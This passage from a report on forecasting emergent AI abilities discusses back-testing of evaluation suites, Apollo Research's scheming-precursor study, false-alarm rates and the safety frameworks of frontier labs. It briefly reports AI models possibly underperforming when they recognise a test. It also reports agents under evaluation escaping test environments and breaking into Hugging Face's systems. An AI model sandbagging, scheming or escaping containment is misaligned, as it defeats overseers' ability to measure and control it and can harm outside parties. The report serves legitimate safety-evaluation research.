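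Tests of related signals have been discouraging. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked the variance of correctly spelled words in a small model's output and found a sharp change at epochs 230 to 250, during the transition itself. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tried a different general-purpose signal, which at first seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead. But it raised false alarms on fresh runs, and turned out to be detecting mainly the experimenters' own changes to training.

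### One model searching for abilities in another

Researchers can automate the search for abilities that nobody has listed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which a "scientist" model proposes a new kind of task and writes code to run and score it. The scientist discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, a "subject" model attempts the task several times, and the program records consistent successes and failures before the next round.

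With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks, at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved one task, a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but failed another, a sequence of three arithmetic operations. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgement (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One highlighted success concerns a solid whose front view, read literally, is seven units tall and whose side view is five, although the two heights should match.

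This search finds abilities that a model already has, so it can help people notice an ability sooner but can't forecast one. It is also limited to tasks that the scientist model can generate. A tester could reuse the collection on each new model, as Lu and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B, and look for groups of tasks on which the model does better than its general factor predicts. The tester should then confirm any unusual result on new tasks whose answers a program can check.

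### What an outside evaluator can use

| Signal | Access needed | Largest system on which it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling or answer probabilities | Public interface, if it reports probabilities | GPT-4 |
| Forecast by fine-tuning | Weights and loss at several checkpoints | OpenLLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| Precursor heads | Weights at several checkpoints | Pythia and OLMo, about 1 billion |
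| Order parameters | The network and its training tasks | Small image networks |
| Local learning coefficient | Weights at several checkpoints | 3 million for stages of training, 1 billion for components |
| Critical slowing down | Frequent measurements during training | No successful forecast in a language model |
| Automated search | Public interface | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

An outsider with only a public interface can use automated search to find tasks that a model fails, then check whether it ever succeeds in 1,000 attempts. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the outsider can also count how many examples each new model needs to learn a task. A falling number would be a rough sign of progress, but the outsider couldn't use it to predict when an ability will appear, because they can't see the training loss.

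Signals measured on training checkpoints give warning before the model is ready to release. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the precursor formed about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival. If the same proportion held in a large run that trained at a steady pace, the warning for an ability due on day 60 would come around day 50. Nobody outside the company would see it unless the company shared its checkpoints.

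## Checking whether warnings come in time and what they should trigger

Ten days' notice before the end of a training run helps only if the developer can check the warning and act on it in that time. Evaluators can estimate how much notice a suite of tests gives by back-testing it, which means picking a past date and working out which alarms the suite would have raised from then on.

### How to back-test a suite

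1. Choose a past date and freeze the suite as it stood then, including its questions, scoring rules and harness.
2. Hide all later models and scores. Estimate the general factor, and the line that predicts each test from it, using only what remains.
3. Write down how large a residual counts as an alarm, what counts as a qualitative change, and how soon a change must follow an alarm to confirm it.
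4. Add the later models in order of release. Count the hits, misses and false alarms, and measure the lead time of each hit.

Suppose 60 models come out in the 30 months after the freeze, and an alarm counts as a hit if a change shows in headline scores within a year. These results are invented:

| Alarm | Change in headline scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 9 | Hit, with six months' lead time |
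| Month 11 | None by month 23 | False alarm |
| Month 24 | Month 26 | Hit, with two months' lead time |
| None | Month 29 | Miss |

The suite caught two of the three changes, and one of its three alarms was false. But with only three changes, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 9% to 99%. A suite that caught all five of five changes could still have a true detection rate as low as 48%. Language models have gone through only a handful of plausible qualitative changes since 2020, so a back-test can rule out a very poor suite but can't confirm that one is reliable.

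The time allowed between alarm and change also affects how many alarms seem correct by chance. If changes arrive at random, once every 18 months on average, an alarm on a randomly chosen day has a 49% chance of being followed by one within a year and a 28% chance within six months. A back-test should therefore compare the suite's alarms with the same number of alarms on random dates.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench jumped between July and October 2026, so a back-test of only those two would use tests already known to have jumped. A fair back-test would include every unusual test that evaluators were running at the freeze date, including those whose scores did not jump. The headline measure must also exclude the tests in the suite. The cleanest option is to freeze a suite today, publish the alarm rules and wait, but this may take years to produce a result.

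### Apollo Research's back-test of its own precursor tests

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a back-test of early-warning tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities it thought were necessary for scheming. One was self-reasoning during a task, such as noticing that a filter is altering the model's own output. The other was theory of mind, which means keeping track of what somebody else knows, for example to avoid spoiling a surprise. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. In July 2025, it checked whether the earlier tests would have given warning of results on the later ones.

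Apollo gave both sets of tests to 22 models, ran each test 100 times per model and recorded the share of successes. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about ten percentage points, so noise between runs was probably not the main problem.

Scores on the precursor tests correlated with general capability at 0.816, using Artificial Analysis's index as Apollo's measure of capability. The correlation for the scheming tests was 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Assuming all 22 models had an index value, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursor tests and −0.01 to 0.71 for the scheming tests.

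Apollo then looked for alarm thresholds that would have worked. For each difficulty level, it combined ten thresholds on the precursors with ten on the scheming tests. A useful pair would justify a claim such as "no model that averages only 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs missed few models, but often because the claim was almost trivially true, for example when the scheming threshold was 0.85. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold missed models. Apollo considered the rates of misses and false alarms unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

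A precursor should also be easier than the ability it precedes, so models should score higher on it. This was mostly true of the easy and medium versions but not of the hard ones. When Apollo used a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, the predictions were poor, though less so for the easy versions. Apollo rated the overall predictive power as low to medium, with the easy precursors somewhat useful and the hard ones neutral or misleading. That rating is generous, because nobody could have known in 2024 which of the later tests would be the most predictable.

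The hard precursors failed mainly because each tended to depend on one unexpected insight. In the hard version of the filter task, the model gets no hint that something is altering its output, and even very capable models often don't check, so they score zero. Many models scored zero on both the medium and hard versions of a test. Scores on those precursors stayed at zero while some models were already scoring above zero on the tests the precursors were meant to precede.

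The scheming tests may also have been hard to predict because they partly measure what a model is inclined to do. A precursor that measures only what a model can do will miss that part.

Apollo recommends testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible, and building a precursor only when that fails. It also calls for more research on predicting test results and hopes other evaluators will back-test their own suites. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, similarly preferred tests of cyberattacks to tests of general coding. But it also thought cheap tests could help evaluators decide when to run expensive ones and spot surprises that deserve a closer look. These are more realistic uses for an early-warning test than predicting a dangerous ability from one score.

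Apollo describes its study as a research note, less rigorous than a paper. The study also compared scores across models instead of tracking them over time, so it can't show how many months of warning a successful precursor would have given.

### What the study means for orthogonal tests

With a correlation of 0.816 with general capability, Apollo's precursors were far from orthogonal. If they were related to the scheming tests only through general capability, we would expect a correlation between the two of

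0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34

which would explain about 11% of the variance in scheming scores. The general index alone would explain 17%. Apollo's poor predictions are therefore roughly what we would expect from precursors that added nothing to a model's general score.

The result counts mainly against precursors that re-measure general capability. An orthogonal precursor would have to explain part of the other 83% of the variance, and the study doesn't show whether any test could. But two of the problems would also affect orthogonal tests. A test on which models score at the floor gives no warning, whatever it correlates with, and a designer can be wrong about which abilities a later ability requires.

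Apollo could check this with its existing data by removing general capability from both sets of scores and correlating the residuals. A positive correlation would mean the precursors carried some information beyond general capability. With 22 models, however, the check would have at least an 80% chance of finding a relationship only if the true correlation was about 0.58 or higher.

### How many alarms would be real

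Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose one release in 20 brings a qualitative change, and a test detects 80% of these changes but raises an alarm on 10% of ordinary releases. Of 1,000 releases, 50 bring a change, and the test detects 40 of them. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

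A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that the two tests make their mistakes separately.

| When to act | Changes caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests raise an alarm | 32 | 10 | 77% |
| Either test raises an alarm | 48 | 181 | 21% |

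Requiring both tests to agree cuts false alarms by 90% but misses eight more changes. It also adds little testing, because the second test only has to run on the 135 releases that set off the first.

It is hard to make the two tests independent, because they might use the same harness or a developer might have trained its model on both kinds of task. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 48 false alarms remain and only 40% of the remaining alarms are real. Running the first test again would not catch these shared mistakes, so different people should write the second test and use a different format.

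The rate of one in 20 is an assumption. If one release in 50 brings a change, 14% of single alarms and 57% of double alarms are real. If one in five does, the figures are 67% and 94%. Nobody knows the true rate, so it makes sense to treat one alarm as a reason to investigate and to save expensive measures for alarms that a second test confirms.

### The gap that precursor tests assume

A correct warning can still come too late. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, examined this problem in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Under the safety plans they describe, a developer names precursor abilities that should appear before a dangerous one and tests for them. If a model shows them, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken enough precautions. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this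 plan assumes a gap in time and computing power between the precursor and the dangerous ability, large enough for evaluators to notice the precursor and for the developer to respond.

They say no method exists for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be. The two abilities could arrive together if both come from a third factor. General capability is an obvious candidate, because a large increase could take a model past both thresholds at once. A precursor independent of general capability avoids that cause, but a new training method could still produce the precursor and the full ability in the same model.

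The precursor may not be necessary either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some orderings are predictable, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. But they see no rigorous way to establish such orderings in general, and an AI system might reach a dangerous ability by a route that people don't use. Forecasters also have no track record of predicting such abilities, and models may become dangerous before forecasters have seen enough generations of them to build one.

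The required gap depends partly on the developer's schedule. Suppose a company tests its models every 12 weeks, takes three weeks to confirm an alarm and needs eight more to strengthen its safeguards. If the precursor appears just after a round of tests, the gap must be at least 23 weeks. Testing every two weeks during training would reduce this to 13 weeks, but confirming the alarm and strengthening the safeguards would still take 11 of them.

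According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped its requirement for a fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A fixed buffer also lasts less time as progress speeds up. The policy gives an illustrative case in which effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or about five if progress doubled in speed.

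Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify assumptions like these, and that outside experts review the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they propose that development of high-risk systems stop. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be justified well today, so enforcing this rule strictly would stop such development now. A milder rule would require developers to publish the size of the gap they rely on and the back-tests that support it.

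The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a release brings no change. In the example with one test, a release that sets off no alarm still has a 1.2% chance of bringing a change, down from 5% before the test. A model may underperform when it recognises a test, and so set off no alarm even though it has the new ability.

### Early-warning thresholds in current safety frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies name dangerous levels of capability and use test results to decide whether a model has reached them. The 2026 documents from three leading developers handle the early-warning step differently:

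| Framework | What raises the alarm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April | An alert threshold that can draw on tests and expert opinion | A closer assessment and a response plan |
| OpenAI, May | Scores on substitute tests, with limits set beforehand | Deeper testing and a judgement on all the evidence |
| Anthropic, July | No preset score | A written case about the risk |

Google DeepMind's approach is the closest of the three to early warning in the ordinary sense. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to have warning before one reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that aim and adds "tracked" capability levels, which cover significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. The company may test more often, or change its alert thresholds, if fast progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

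After an alarm, Google DeepMind may also move the threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This is sensible if the old threshold was too cautious, but the company should first record the alarm as false. Otherwise, nobody will be able to work out the suite's false-alarm rate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

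Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs scalable tests on a model before deployment and decides in advance which scores indicate that it may have reached a new tier of risk. Experts then try to break the model's safeguards, and outside groups may run more expensive tests. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to elicit an ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This policy leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, which is reasonable as long as the first response is not too expensive.

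Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. It argues that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its best tests change too often to approve in advance. Its staff write risk reports every three to six months. If they find that a model in internal use poses certain kinds of risk significantly greater than those already analysed, they also publish an analysis within 30 days. This approach can account for an unexpected ability that no threshold describes, but it is much harder to back-test because there is no fixed rule to apply to past models.

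One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. This criterion measures how fast general capability improves, so it would not detect a new ability that appears without a general rise.

None of the three frameworks treats an unexplained residual as an alarm, but one would fit naturally into Google DeepMind's process. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, using information such as model size and general benchmark scores. A version with ordinary general scores and one new ability could go through that check without triggering a full assessment. A large residual on an orthogonal test could be another reason to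 carry one out.

In these documents, governments act mainly as lawmakers, advisers and testers. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. The framework counts a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI still chooses the test scores that raise an alarm. Government institutes also test models before release. By early 2025, the British and American institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on outside benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Open Philanthropy describes Cybench as measuring a precursor of catastrophic cyber abilities, so the institutes face the same question as the companies about the gap between the precursor and those abilities.

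### OpenAI's alarm over Astra

OpenAI's tests of Astra in summer 2026 show how one of these thresholds worked in practice. The company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

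On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had concluded this the night before from a few days of test results and expert opinions. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI also stopped any work on Astra that did not meet these controls.

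In early September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed the alarm and placed the model at the Critical level, where OpenAI had never placed a model before. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the meantime. The company took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, and it released Astra a day later.

That was enough time to strengthen the safeguards on Astra, but not to prevent a related incident. In the three weeks before the announcement, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environments at least three times and once broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says that a different unreleased model was behind the break-in. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests. Evaluators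 therefore need strong containment before they get any alarm, because testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm.

Astra's alarm shows that a company can act on incomplete evidence within days if it has decided beforehand what would count as an alarm. It doesn't show that orthogonal tests work, because OpenAI was watching for a danger it had already defined, and Astra was also more capable than its predecessors in many other ways.

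### Matching the response to the evidence

A response to an alarm is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real. If that probability is 30%, the response has to prevent harm greater than 3.4 times its cost. At 77%, 1.3 times is enough. One alarm easily justifies a re-run because re-runs cost so little, while delaying a release requires stronger evidence or a more serious danger.

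The following scheme is a proposal, with time limits that a developer could adjust:

| Evidence | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One residual passes the threshold | Run the test again on fresh questions | One week |
| The residual repeats | Check the harness and computing budget, and run a second, separately built test | Two weeks |
| The second test agrees | Restrict access to the model, tighten security and bring in outside testers to look for dangerous uses | Four weeks |
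| The testers cannot rule out severe harm | Pause work that falls short of the safeguards and delay the release | Until outside reviewers accept the safeguards |

With the accuracy assumed earlier, about 14 releases in 100 would set off the first response, and about four would reach the third. Roughly three of those four would involve a real change. If the checks don't produce an answer within a time limit, the case should move to the next response. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a delay by never finishing them. Evidence of immediate danger should trigger a later response directly, as it did with Astra.

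At the third response, the testers have to find out what the new ability makes possible, which is harder than measuring progress towards a known danger. For example, if a model was unusually good at learning from practice, they could have it attempt many tasks similar to those in its existing safety tests and then repeat the tests.

The main objection to delaying a release is that competitors may carry on. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

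That objection is strongest against long pauses and weak against the first two responses, which take three weeks at most and can run alongside other work. Short delays also seem commercially possible. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra in August and then held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September.

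Outside evaluators can carry out the first two responses on any public model and publish the results, but they can't delay a release. OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and a designated officer. Developers could at least agree to tell outside testers about every alarm when it happens and to log the cause of each one, including alarms that led to nothing. After a few years, that log would allow a much better back-test than anyone can run today.
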